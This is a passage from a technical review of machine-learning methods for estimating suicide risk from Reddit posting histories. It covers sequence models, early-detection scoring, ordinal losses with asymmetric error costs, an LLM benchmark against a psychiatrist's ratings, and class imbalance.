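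Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model the posting history in a prompt and ask for a forecast, without training it on labelled sequences. Li and Zhao (2025), in *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, did this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They used 500 cases from r/SuicideWatch, each with three consecutive posts by one user. In the prompt, they defined the four risk levels, gave a worked example and asked the model to rate the first two posts and then predict the level of the third. The published prompt includes the posts in order but without their dates.

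### Do earlier posts improve the estimates?

Most published comparisons do not directly test whether the history, order or timing of posts helps. A direct test would run the same model on the latest post alone and then with earlier posts added. Researchers could then shuffle the posts to see whether order matters and remove the dates to see whether timing does.

When Yang and colleagues removed the Transformer layers from their model, macro F1 fell from 0.5193 to 0.5020. They present this as evidence that the Transformer captures complex dependencies over time. However, the reduced model still received all five posts and all the time gaps, and still combined them by attention pooling. The difference of 0.0173 therefore measures the value of the Transformer layers as a way of combining posts. It does not measure how well the model would do with only the fifth post.

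The apparent gain from the Transformer may also be noise. Yang and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, but their full model scored 0.5193 in this test and 0.5091 on the same enlarged dataset in a comparison with rival models. That difference is more than half the apparent gain. In this test, a version without the statistics on post length and spacing scored 0.5094, slightly above the full model's lower score. The Transformer may well help a little, but this experiment can't establish that.

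Li and colleagues report a much larger improvement on their own data. They use a graded F-score, which counts a prediction above the true risk level as a false positive and one below it as a false negative. On their 237 frequent posters, the protective-factor model scored 0.6617 and the next-best model scored 0.5600. The lead was only 0.0173 on the larger RSD-15K set and 0.0032 on the 500-user Reddit C-SSRS set.

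The graded scores obscure how often the model underestimates risk, which matters for screening. The published precision and recall imply that it predicted the right level for about 49% of next posts by the frequent posters, too high a level for 11% and too low a level for 40%. For the closest rival, the shares were roughly 39%, 22% and 39%. The new model therefore does better because it overestimates less often, but it underestimates about as often as its rival. GPT-4, a 2023 model that Li and colleagues prompted for the same task, predicted too high a level for about 71% of posts.

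The lead of ten percentage points is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but Li and colleagues chose the history length that scored best on the same data, which inflates the result. The next-best model also uses past posts and their timing, so the lead doesn't measure how much history helps. When they varied the number of past posts, the score peaked at four and declined with longer histories, but they didn't test histories of just one post. Removing the part of the model that learns how the influence of risk and protective factors changes lowered the score on RSD-15K from 0.6861 to 0.6764, and removing protective factors alone lowered it only slightly.

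Li and Zhao tested whether other people's replies help. All their prompts included both earlier posts, and some also included the comments below them. With comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 13 more of the 500 cases right and GPT-5 nine more, while Qwen3-4B got 25 fewer. A net gain of 13 would just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance if the comments had corrected 28 answers and made 15 others wrong, but not if more answers had changed in both directions. Li and Zhao don't report these counts.

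History had a far greater effect on the human annotators. After reading the two earlier posts and their comments, they raised the level of 171 of the 500 latest posts and lowered none. Li and Zhao conclude that people underestimate risk when they judge a post alone. But their labelling rules made increases very likely, because any mention of a past attempt, however old, puts the user at Attempt. The share of users at that level rose from 7.2% with one post to 17.6% with all three. They interpret this as a sign that users' risk was escalating, but under their rules the share would tend to rise as annotators read more text, even if nobody's risk had changed.

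Tseriotou and colleagues came closer to testing directly whether history helps. In their competition, teams rated the well-being of Reddit users from 1 to 10 after each post, and the organisers compared these ratings with scores from clinically trained annotators. The organisers also tested Llama 3.1, a small language model from 2024, on each post alone and with recent posts added. Adding recent posts raised its mean squared error, for which lower is better, from 4.22 to 4.46.

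This small overall change combines two large changes in opposite directions. Adding history cut the error from 4.67 to 1.67 on posts by people who were functioning worst, but raised it from 3.20 to 7.06 on posts by those functioning best. The most likely explanation is that Llama gave lower scores when the prompt included earlier distress, even if the distress had passed. In a screening system, such a shift would reduce missed cases and increase false alarms without making the model better at distinguishing people at risk from others. The test covered only 94 posts from ten timelines, so even these differences could depend on a few people.

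A larger study suggests that long histories do help, though for a different outcome. Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, followed 6,337 ordinary Reddit users, 12.1% of whom eventually posted in a mental health community such as r/depression. They used the C-index to measure how well models ranked users. This is the chance that, of two users, a model gives the higher risk to the one who posts in such a community sooner. A word-count model scored 0.763 with users' full histories and 0.677 with their ten latest posts.

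Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the order of posts carries information. An LSTM that received the posts in sequence scored 0.790, against 0.758 for a simpler model that received their average vector. The standard deviations across test groups were 0.012 and 0.018, so the gain is larger than the usual variation. But the LSTM is also more flexible, and its input is longer for users who have posted more, a difference that averaging removes. Without a test on shuffled posts, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from order. Among users known to have joined a mental health community, the LSTM was worse than word counts at ranking how soon they would join, scoring 0.667 against 0.698.

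The main comparisons look like this side by side.

| Study and model | Measure | First version | Second version | What the second version adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Macro F1 | 0.5020 | 0.5193 | Transformer layers; both versions use five posts |
| Li and Zhao, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weighted F1 | 0.6300 | 0.6546 | Other people's comments; both versions use two posts |
| Li and Zhao, GPT-5 | Weighted F1 | 0.5675 | 0.5950 | The same |
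| Li and Zhao, Qwen3-4B | Weighted F1 | 0.5326 | 0.4694 | The same |
| Tseriotou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Squared error (lower is better) | 4.22 | 4.46 | Recent posts |
| Ahmed and colleagues, word counts | C-index | 0.677 | 0.763 | All posts instead of the latest ten |
| Ahmed and colleagues, post vectors | C-index | 0.758 | 0.790 | An LSTM instead of an average |

Gains of one to three hundredths in F1 are too small to trust from a single run. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point can shift its score by a similar amount, so Wang and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times and averaged the results. Researchers would also need to compare the versions user by user, because several sequences from one person are not independent evidence. For now, it is plausible that more text helps a model recognise who is generally in distress, but these comparisons give no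 good evidence that also using the order or timing of posts improves predictions of suicide risk.

### Detecting a change within a timeline

Models can also be used to detect when a person's state changes, rather than what level it has reached. *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition on this problem at CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology. Teams had to find "moments of change" in a user's posts, and could then use what they found in a second task, assessing the user's suicide risk.

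A moment of change can be a switch or an escalation. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026) defines a switch as a sudden, substantial change in well-being between two consecutive posts, and an escalation as a gradual intensification of mood over several posts. Mara's first five posts would probably form an escalation, and her grateful sixth post a switch.

Both kinds of change can be for the better, so a detected change is not necessarily a warning. A platform that relied on change alone would also miss people whose condition is constantly bad, such as someone who is severely suicidal in every post. In the 2025 data, Tseriotou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.44 between the moments of change that annotators had marked in 2022 and the size of the shifts in well-being from one post to the next.

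Escalations are also easier to find in hindsight. On Reddit they lasted 2.8 posts on average, and an annotator with the whole timeline can mark the first of those posts as the beginning of a decline. When that post appears, a live system has only it and the earlier posts. Waiting for later posts to confirm the decline delays the warning, but flagging immediately will also flag many ordinary bad days.

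The organisers made change detection a task again in 2026 (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). Participants now also had to identify "self-states", combinations of feelings, behaviour, thoughts and desires that help or hinder a person in meeting basic needs. In *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) combined votes from three language models to identify the self-states in each post, then trained a classifier to detect changes from the results. Their system came first at recognising self-states and fourth at detecting change. This design makes it easier to check why the system reported a change, but mistakes in identifying self-states carry over into change detection.

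### Scoring late warnings

Ordinary accuracy measures count a correct warning the same however late it arrives. The eRisk campaigns, annual competitions on detecting risks such as depression and self-harm from people's posts, try to account for this delay. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the competition's server released each user's discussion threads one at a time. After each thread, a system could issue a final alert or wait for more.

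The campaigns' best-known measure is the Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE). *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the cost that it assigns to each user:

- 0 if the user is not at risk and gets no alert
- c_fp if the user is not at risk and gets an alert
- c_fn if the user is at risk and gets no alert
- lc(k) × c_tp if the user is at risk and gets an alert after k posts

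The delay cost is

lc(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

where o is a deadline that the organisers choose, usually 5 or 50 posts. In the first campaign, c_fn and c_tp were both 1, and c_fp was about 0.13, the share of users in the test who had depression. ERDE is the average cost over all users, so lower is better.

Suppose Mara is at risk and the deadline is 5 posts. The penalty for an alert is 0.05 after her second post, 0.27 after her fourth, 0.50 after her fifth and 0.95 after her eighth. The penalty for no alert is 1, so an alert after the eighth post scores barely better than none. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) explains that the measure treats late detection as equivalent to a missed case because late detection can have serious consequences. This is too harsh for suicide risk, because someone who is still alive and in distress at her eighth post can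 still benefit from help.

ERDE can also give poor systems respectable scores. In 2025, when 102 of the 909 users had depression, several systems flagged practically everyone and another flagged only about four people, one of them correctly. Parapar and colleagues report an ERDE of 0.11 for both approaches at a deadline of 5. The scores match because ERDE penalises false alarms lightly. If the penalty is 1 for a missed case and p for a false alarm, where p is the share of users at risk, then flagging nobody gives an average penalty of p. Flagging everyone immediately gives about p × (1 − p), which is nearly the same when p is small.

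Parapar and colleagues also note that ERDE's penalty for late alerts rises very steeply around the deadline, and that even a system that correctly flags every case after one post has an error above zero. They therefore also report a latency-weighted F1, which multiplies ordinary F1 by a speed factor of 1 for an alert after one post and 0.97 after eight. Whether a system counts as good at early detection depends heavily on the measure. The most accurate entry in 2025 had an F1 of 0.85 and a typical delay of eight posts, which gave a weighted score of 0.82. On ERDE with a deadline of 5, the same entry scored 0.09 and did worse than an entry that had an F1 of only 0.56 but usually raised its alerts after two posts.

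Researchers can use a scoring rule to train models as well as rank them. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) adds a heavy penalty for late alerts during training. The penalty is a simplified version of ERDE's because standard training methods can't use the exact formula. Any quirks in the measure can then affect how the model behaves.

Both measures count delay in posts instead of hours. Mara's fourth post came 36 days after her first, but another user might write four posts in an hour, and an alert on the fourth post would get the same penalty for delay in both cases. The measures also count from the first post in the record, not from the start of the illness. If someone became depressed in the third year of posting, an alert on the first post would still get nearly full credit as an early warning.

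"Early" is even harder to define on a forum where everyone is struggling. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) raises this problem for a dataset in which even the comparison users were already at some risk. There, as on r/SuicideWatch, a system has to recognise when someone's risk becomes high enough to call for action. Scoring that fairly would require annotators to record when each person reached that point, rather than give the whole history a single label.

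### Where timing misleads

Most people don't post often enough for a sequence model to work. Li and Zhao drew their cases from a collection of 139,455 posts that 76,186 people had written on r/SuicideWatch over two years, an average of 1.8 each. Since everyone wrote at least one post, at most about a fifth can have written five or more, and a system that needs five posts from the forum would miss the rest. It could also use their posts from elsewhere on Reddit, but those may have little to do with the person's distress.

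Even among people who post often, the same gap between posts can mean different things. Tseriotou and colleagues give a median gap of almost 23 hours in their earlier Reddit data and about one hour on TalkLife, a peer-support network. A model that had learned on Reddit to treat hourly posts as a sign of crisis would raise many false alarms on TalkLife, where that pace is typical. It could also miss someone who goes from posting monthly to posting weekly, because a weekly pace is still slow compared with other users. Comparing people with their own past behaviour would help, but only once the system had collected enough of their posts.

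Deleted posts distort both the text and the gaps between posts. If Mara deletes her fourth post, in which she wished she could stop existing, the model loses the strongest evidence that came before her fifth. The gap before the fifth also grows from two days to 11, so her posting seems to slow down just as it is speeding up. A platform that kept a copy would avoid this error but might flag her for words she had withdrawn. Deletion also makes research data differ from live data. Researchers who collect posts years later miss those that users or moderators have since removed, which may include some of the most alarming.

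Silence is even harder to interpret, because people may stop posting when they recover, go on holiday, move to another platform or die. Yang and colleagues' model encodes a gap only when the next post arrives, so it can't respond to an ongoing silence. A platform could add the number of days since the last post as a signal, but flagging everyone who went quiet would probably produce mostly false alerts.

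A long silence at the end of a record can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. Ahmed and colleagues ended each person's record when they joined a mental health community, or on a common date in 2026 if they never joined. Those who never joined could have been inactive for months by that date, so a long final silence indicated which group someone belonged to. Including that silence raised the C-index of a model based on posting activity from 0.797 to 0.823, and they rightly discount the higher figure. Their highest score, 0.941, probably has a related problem, because the model used both the number of posts and the posting rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the length of a user's record, which is almost the same as the time the model has to rank.

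A system raises false alarms when it treats old statements as current, and it can learn to do this from labels that count any past attempt. Krishnan and colleagues handle this better by having a language model score several aspects of a post separately. One scale distinguishes past attempts from a current or recent one, and another rates how immediate the danger seems, from no mention of time to imminent. A reviewer could then see that someone has a serious history but no sign of a present crisis, which a single risk level can't show.

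Because suicidal thoughts can change within hours, a system can rate every post correctly and still miss a crisis that occurs between two of them. Someone may also post at their worst moment and feel safer by the time a reviewer reads the flag the next morning. Rescoring people after every post keeps the estimate more current, but over a year it also creates many more chances for a false alarm.

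## How should errors be counted when the risk levels are ordered?

Most of the models described so far produce a probability for each risk level. To train or test them, researchers have to decide how bad each wrong answer is. If annotators put Mara at Attempt and the model predicts Behavior, she might still get a prompt response. If it predicts Indicator, she might get none. The usual training method treats these errors as equally bad. The usual scores for ordered levels penalize an answer more the further it is from the correct level, but they penalize an answer that is too low no more than one that is too high.

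### Training a model to respect the order

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a single case is

loss = −log(p_true)

where p_true is the probability the model gave to the correct level. How it divided the rest among the wrong levels makes no difference. Suppose the correct level is Attempt, and two models each give it a probability of 0.10. Model A puts 0.70 on Indicator, Model B puts 0.70 on Behavior, and both put 0.10 on each of the other levels. Both have a loss of 2.30, so nothing in training favours Model B.

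One remedy is to give partial credit to nearby levels. In 2021, Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues, in *Towards ordinal suicide ideation detection on social media*, introduced SISMO, a model that learns from "soft" labels of this kind. Li and colleagues use the same idea and write out the formula. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 3 and t is the correct one, the target for level i is

target_i = e^(−α × |i − t|) / Σ_k e^(−α × |k − t|)

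and the loss becomes −Σ_i target_i × log(p_i). The number α controls how quickly the credit falls with distance. At α = 0 every level gets the same credit, and at very high values only the correct level gets any. The default in *sismo-wsdm*, the published code for SISMO, is 1.8. With four levels, an Attempt case then has a target of 0.835 for Attempt, 0.138 for Behavior, 0.023 for Ideation and 0.004 for Indicator.

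A model that fitted the soft labels perfectly would give Attempt a probability of only 0.84 even in an unmistakable Attempt case, so its outputs need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities. Soft labels also ignore whether an error overstates or understates the risk. For a Behavior case, Ideation and Attempt both get a target of 0.122. Li and colleagues justify their loss by the seriousness of rating a high-risk case as low-risk, but their formula penalises the opposite error just as heavily.

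Another remedy replaces the single choice among four levels with three yes-or-no questions: is the level above Indicator, is it above Ideation, and is it above Behavior? This is the approach of CORAL (short for "consistent rank logits"), which Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, developed for guessing people's ages from photographs. The model condenses everything it has read into one score s and calculates

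P(level > k) = σ(s + b_k)

where σ, as before, gives a value between 0 and 1, and b_k is an offset learned separately for each question. The loss adds up the cross-entropy of the three answers. An Attempt case that the model calls Indicator gets all three answers wrong, while one that it calls Behavior gets only one wrong.

The two remedies both separate Model A from Model B:

| Loss on the Attempt case | Model A, 0.70 on Indicator | Model B, 0.70 on Behavior |
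|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Soft labels, α = 1.8 | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| CORAL | 5.12 | 2.63 |

The shared score also keeps the three answers consistent. An earlier method learned separate weights for each question, so it could give a 30% chance that a case was above Ideation and a 40% chance that it was above Behavior, which is impossible. Cao and colleagues prove that when CORAL's loss is at its minimum, the offsets never increase from one question to the next, which rules out such contradictions. Yang and colleagues, who use CORAL in one of their model's two output layers, print the offsets in the opposite order. With their formula, that order would make every case more likely to be above Behavior than above Indicator. This is probably an error only in the paper's text, because training would push the offsets into the right order.

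Using a single score is a strong assumption, because anything in a post that makes "above Indicator" more likely must also make "above Behavior" more likely. That is reasonable for age, the scale on which Cao and colleagues tested CORAL, but less so for risk levels whose order is doubtful, as in schemes that put any past attempt at the top. A later method, CORN, learns to answer each successive question from a narrower set of cases, and it predicted better than CORAL in the experiments of *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021). To rely less on the single score, Yang and colleagues average CORAL's probabilities with those of an ordinary classifier.

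### Two scores that ignore direction

Researchers usually report one of two scores for ordered predictions. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of levels between the prediction and the label:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |label − prediction|

Quadratic weighted kappa, which measured agreement between annotators earlier, can also measure agreement between a model and the labels. *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019) gives it as

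QWK = 1 − (Σ w_ij × O_ij) / (Σ w_ij × E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (C − 1)²

Here O_ij is the number of cases with label i and prediction j, E_ij is the number expected by chance, and C is the number of levels. An error of three levels counts as much as three one-level errors in MAE and as much as nine in QWK.

MAE and QWK can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Yang and colleagues' original dataset had 2,480 samples at Indicator, 3,536 at Ideation, 1,019 at Behavior and 348 at Attempt. A program that always answered "Ideation" would have an MAE of 0.57 on that mix, because it would be off by at most one level on every sample except the 348 at Attempt. Their trained model had a worse MAE, 0.72. But its QWK was 0.24, while the constant answer would get 0 because it doesn't distinguish between users. An MAE therefore means little unless researchers also report the MAE of the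 best constant answer.

Neither MAE nor QWK depends on the direction of the errors, since |i − j| and (i − j)² stay the same when i and j are swapped. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the numerator of QWK is the average squared distance between label and prediction, apart from a scaling factor. Suppose two models each classify 100 users, 25 at each level, and get 80 right. The first rates ten Indicator users and ten Ideation users one level too high. The second rates ten Behavior users and ten Attempt users one level too low. Both have an MAE of 0.20 and a QWK of 0.91. A clinic would not consider them equally good, because the second underestimates the risk for 20 of the 50 people at the two highest levels.

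Li and colleagues use graded precision and recall, which separate overestimates from underestimates but count a three-level error the same as a one-level error. Combining the two measures into an F-score also loses the direction of the errors. If a is the share of exactly right answers, the graded F-score always equals 2a / (1 + a), so it is accuracy on a different scale. Li and colleagues train their model to take distance into account, but the score they use to rank it ignores both distance and direction.

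*Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) argues that any weighted kappa loses information by condensing the results into one number. The simplest protection is to publish the full table of labels against predictions, so that anyone can apply their own weights to the errors.

### Choosing a level when errors have different costs

Suppose a model gives Mara a probability of 0.40 for Indicator, 0.30 for Ideation, 0.20 for Behavior and 0.10 for Attempt. The likeliest level is Indicator, and most systems would output that. Now suppose that rating someone too high costs 1 unit per level and rating someone too low costs 3. The expected cost of each possible output is the cost of each error multiplied by its probability:

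| Output | From over-rating | From under-rating | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 0 | 3 × (0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 3) = 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ideation | 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 | 3 × (0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 2) = 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Behavior | 0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 1.1 | 3 × (0.10 × 1) = 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Attempt | 0.40 × 3 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The best output is Behavior, even though the model gives Indicator twice the probability. Indicator is the worst choice because there is a 60% chance that the true risk level is higher.

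A quicker method gives the same answer. Let q be the probability that the true level is above the one under consideration. Moving up one level reduces the penalty by 3 units if the true level is higher and increases it by 1 unit if it isn't. Moving up is therefore worthwhile when 3q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above 0.25. Mara's chance of being above Indicator is 0.60, above Ideation 0.30 and above Behavior 0.10, so we move up twice from Indicator and stop at Behavior.

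CORAL estimates these probabilities. Its standard rule counts how many exceed 0.5, which here gives Ideation. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if over-rating and under-rating are equally bad. If under-rating is r times as bad as over-rating, the cut-off should be 1 / (1 + r). For Mara's probabilities, the best output changes with r as follows.

| Cost of under-rating relative to over-rating | Best output |
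|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Indicator |
| 0.67 to 2.33 | Ideation |
| 2.33 to 9 | Behavior |
| Above 9 | Attempt |

The choice also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If the true chance that Mara is above Ideation were 0.24 instead of 0.30, the best output with errors weighted three to one would be Ideation. Probabilities that are off by a few points can therefore lead to the wrong choice even when the errors are weighted correctly.

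Penalties don't have to rise in equal steps. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (Dvora, Haba and Singer, 2026) uses a cost matrix, a table with a separate penalty for every combination of true and predicted level. In its asymmetric example, the penalty for rating a case one, two or three levels too high is 4, 6 or 8, and the penalty for rating it too low is twice as much. The first level of error adds more to the penalty than each further level does. With these penalties and Mara's probabilities, Ideation and Behavior would tie at an expected penalty of 4.4.

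Dvora and colleagues built the costs into the training loss so that the model learns to avoid high-cost errors. They tested this on 3,662 retinal photographs, graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. Compared with cross-entropy, their method lowered the average cost for three types of neural network, from 1.883 to 1.755 for the first, from 1.900 to 1.860 for the second and from 2.068 to 2.054 for the third. These gains are small, and a soft-label method did slightly better with the first network, at 1.742.

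The comparison also put cross-entropy at a disadvantage, because the models trained with it made the same predictions whether or not the costs were symmetric. Dvora and colleagues used the costs only to score those predictions. Choosing the output with the lowest expected cost might have closed the gap without retraining. In suicide screening, applying costs after training would also let a helpline and a platform use the same model with different costs, and either could change its costs when its response changed.

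### Who should set the costs?

The ratio of three to one is only an illustration, and a developer can't learn the right one from any dataset of labelled posts. A developer who doesn't choose a ratio still applies one by default. Choosing the most likely level treats all errors as equally bad, and leaving CORAL's cut-off at 0.5 treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad.

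Dvora and colleagues want experts in the field to decide how much each error should count. In suicide screening, clinicians can judge the harm when a response comes too late or is too weak. People who have been suicidal should also have a say, because overrating risk also harms them. Krishnan and colleagues warn that it can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation or the loss of a place where the person felt safe to talk, and that either can deter people from seeking help later. A platform should not decide alone, because it pays for reviewers but doesn't bear most of the harm from a missed case.

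One way to get a ratio is to ask these groups how many people they would accept rating one level too high to avoid rating one person one level too low. The answer will probably differ from level to level. If people rated Attempt are sent emergency responders and people rated Behavior get a call from a counsellor, rating a Behavior case as Attempt does more harm than rating an Indicator case as Ideation. With four levels there are 12 possible errors, and each could have its own weight. The weights also have to fit how the levels are defined. If a scheme gives its highest rating to someone who recovered from an attempt years ago, rating her lower may do no harm.

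### A test on 516 posts rated by a psychiatrist

The benchmark by Krishnan and colleagues shows how much the choice of score can matter. Over one week in May 2026, they collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch by hand. A psychiatrist, Jungjin Kim, rated 127 of them as Indicator, 54 as Ideation, 123 as Behavior and 212 as Attempt. Ideation covers passive thoughts and marked distress, Behavior covers active thoughts with signs such as looking into methods, and Attempt covers both past and imminent attempts.

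Krishnan and colleagues then compared several kinds of system. OpenAI's moderation interface, which scores text for harmful content, returns self-harm scores instead of risk levels, so they converted these to the four levels with cut-offs they chose by looking at how the scores were distributed. They also gave general-purpose language models a prompt by Kim that defined the levels. Finally, they trained some conventional classifiers on the posts, always testing them on posts left out of training. The first row below is calculated from the label counts, for comparison.

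| System | Macro F1 | QWK | MAE | F1 on high/low split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attempt" for every post | 0.146 | 0 | 1.186 | 0.787 |
| OpenAI moderation, best version | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.680 | 0.860 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.669 | 0.858 |
| MentalBERT with logistic regression | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.659 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.509 | 0.625 | 0.649 | 0.724 |
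| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.587 | 0.855 |
| Claude Fable 5, prompted | 0.520 | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.537 | 0.836 |

The last column merges the levels into two groups, with Behavior and Attempt as high and the others as low. The moderation interface has the best score, at 0.860. But 335 of the 516 posts are in the high group, so calling every post high would score 0.787, and GPT-4o does worse than that. The 0.860 also doesn't measure how well the interface finds suicidal people among ordinary users, because all the posts come from a crisis forum. Krishnan and colleagues state that their benchmark contains no ordinary posts on which to test detection. They also deliberately kept more posts that seemed to belong to the less common levels, so the mix of levels can't show how many alerts a platform would get.

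On all four levels, the interface does much worse. It rated 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. These errors lower its macro F1, which counts each level equally, to 0.395 (95% interval 0.354 to 0.439). Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the prompted models, reached 0.562 (0.519 to 0.599). These intervals are far apart, but the QWK intervals overlap slightly, so the advantage on QWK is less certain.

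Krishnan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the clinical wording of the prompt, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it, because the two systems also differ in design and purpose. A fairer test would give the same language models a prompt that names the rating scale without defining its levels. Kim also wrote the definitions and the prompt before assigning all 516 reference labels himself. This order stopped him from adjusting the definitions and the prompt to fit the labels, but a model that follows his prompt still has an advantage when his judgment is the standard. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts and never differed from him by more than one level, but 20 posts are too few to show how they would have rated the rest. As Krishnan and colleagues put it, a higher score means that a method is closer to this clinician, not necessarily that it is more correct.

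This may also help explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models could be worse at judging the posts, or they could be interpreting the definitions differently from Kim.

Ideation was the hardest level for every kind of system, and none had an F1 above 0.324 on it. The word-count classifiers never predicted it, yet the one in the table got 56.8% of posts exactly right, more than any prompted model except Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 54 Ideation posts were available for training or testing, but Krishnan and colleagues think the main difficulty is telling passive suicidal thoughts from general distress, a distinction that a single post may not make clear.

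Adding examples of rated posts to the prompt improved the model's ordering of posts by risk more than its choice of the exact risk level. With 32 examples, Claude Haiku 4.5's QWK rose from 0.698 to 0.769 on the 452 posts not set aside as possible examples, and its MAE fell from 0.529 to 0.440, while macro F1 hardly changed. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering lowered macro F1 on the full set to 0.435 and QWK to 0.468.

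On a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician, some unrelated to suicide, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.5% with step-by-step reasoning, but QWK fell from 0.878 to 0.830. Krishnan and colleagues count the rise in accuracy as an improvement. However, the figures imply that although the model made fewer mistakes, their average size grew from 1.02 levels to 1.18.

The moderation interface scored only 0.40 to 0.43 on the high/low split of these sentences. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to rate low-risk sentences too highly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because calling all 405 sentences high would score 0.50. The version that did best on Reddit scored 0.40, so it must also have put at least 33 of the 135 high-risk sentences in the low group.

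None of the benchmark's scores penalises rating a post too low more than rating it too high. The closest it comes is a prompt, tested with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that tells the model to choose the higher level when in doubt. This prompt raised QWK from 0.652 to 0.675 and the high/low F1 from 0.776 to 0.818. Even so, the model correctly labelled only 94 of the 212 posts at the top level, Attempt, and rated the other 118 too low.

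Unequal error costs could change which system is best. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a lower MAE than the moderation interface, by 0.143 levels per post. If under-rating cost three times as much as over-rating, the interface would be the better choice if its average under-rating were at least 0.072 levels per post lower than Haiku's. That is plausible because the interface assigns Attempt so often, but MAE and QWK can't show whether it is true.

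## What does the shortage of high-risk examples do to training and to reported scores?

Even with well-chosen penalties for errors, a model needs enough training examples of a risk level to recognise it, and the most serious levels usually have the fewest. The original dataset that Yang and colleagues used for the 2025 IEEE BigData Cup has 7,383 sequences. The last column shows how a program that always answered "Ideation" would score on them.

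| Level | Sequences | Share | F1 if the answer is always "Ideation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 2,480 | 33.6% | 0 |
| Ideation | 3,536 | 47.9% | 0.648 |
| Behavior | 1,019 | 13.8% | 0 |
| Attempt | 348 | 4.7% | 0 |

The program would be right 48% of the time and miss every Attempt case. Weighted F1 multiplies each level's F1 by its share of the examples and adds the results. The other three levels have an F1 of zero, so the total is 0.479 × 0.648 = 0.31. Macro F1 is the plain average of the four F1 scores, which is 0.16.

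Ordinary training pushes a model towards this behaviour. Before it has learned anything from the text, a model can reduce its cross-entropy by giving every user the probabilities in the "Share" column. To rate a user Attempt rather than Ideation, it then needs evidence more than ten times as common in Attempt cases as in Ideation cases. With so few Attempt cases to learn from, it may never learn to recognise such evidence.

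### Weights, copies and focal loss

Developers can give rare levels more weight in the loss. They often make each level's weight inversely proportional to its number of examples, so that one Attempt sequence in this dataset counts as much as ten Ideation sequences. The model still has only 348 Attempt sequences to learn from, and any mislabelled ones now distort training ten times as much. Oversampling, which repeats the rare cases, has much the same effect, but it also lengthens training and makes it easier for the model to memorise individual posts.

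Class weights often fail to solve the problem. *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning* (Lovitt, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used them to train BERT, an early language model, on 500 posts from the 2024 Cup, 41 of which were labelled Attempt. BERT got 57% of posts right but had an F1 of 0 on Attempt. *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) also tried class weights on these data and found them ineffective.

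Focal loss gives more weight to cases that the model finds difficult:

loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × log(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct level, α is the class weight, and γ controls how strongly training concentrates on difficult cases. Yang and colleagues set γ to 2. Under cross-entropy, a case with p = 0.1 has 22 times the loss of a case with p = 0.9. Under focal loss with the same α, it has about 1,770 times the loss. Rare cases are often difficult, but so are mislabeled cases, and focal loss concentrates on both.

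Focal loss makes up a fifth of the total loss that Yang and colleagues use. They did not test their model without it, so it is unclear from their results whether it helps. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, tested 31 common techniques on the 1,635 labelled posts of the 2026 Cup, and only five helped reliably. One of the five was reweighting labels by their rarity, on a task where the number of examples per label ranged from 8 to 745. A loss that concentrates on the most difficult examples did not help reliably. It beat the ordinary loss in one training run and did worse in the next two, although the three runs differed only in their random starting point.

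### Adding new examples

Another approach is to create new high-risk examples. Yang and colleagues had a language model write three new versions of each Attempt sequence, with instructions to preserve the meaning, first-person voice and severity. These paraphrases add wording but no new people or circumstances. Each paraphrase also keeps the original sequence's label, although that label describes the sixth post and the language model rewrote only the first five.

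Yang and colleagues also altered posts at random during training, for example by deleting a tenth of the words. This takes almost no effort but can change a post's meaning. If someone writes that they do not want to die, deleting "not" reverses the statement while the label stays the same.

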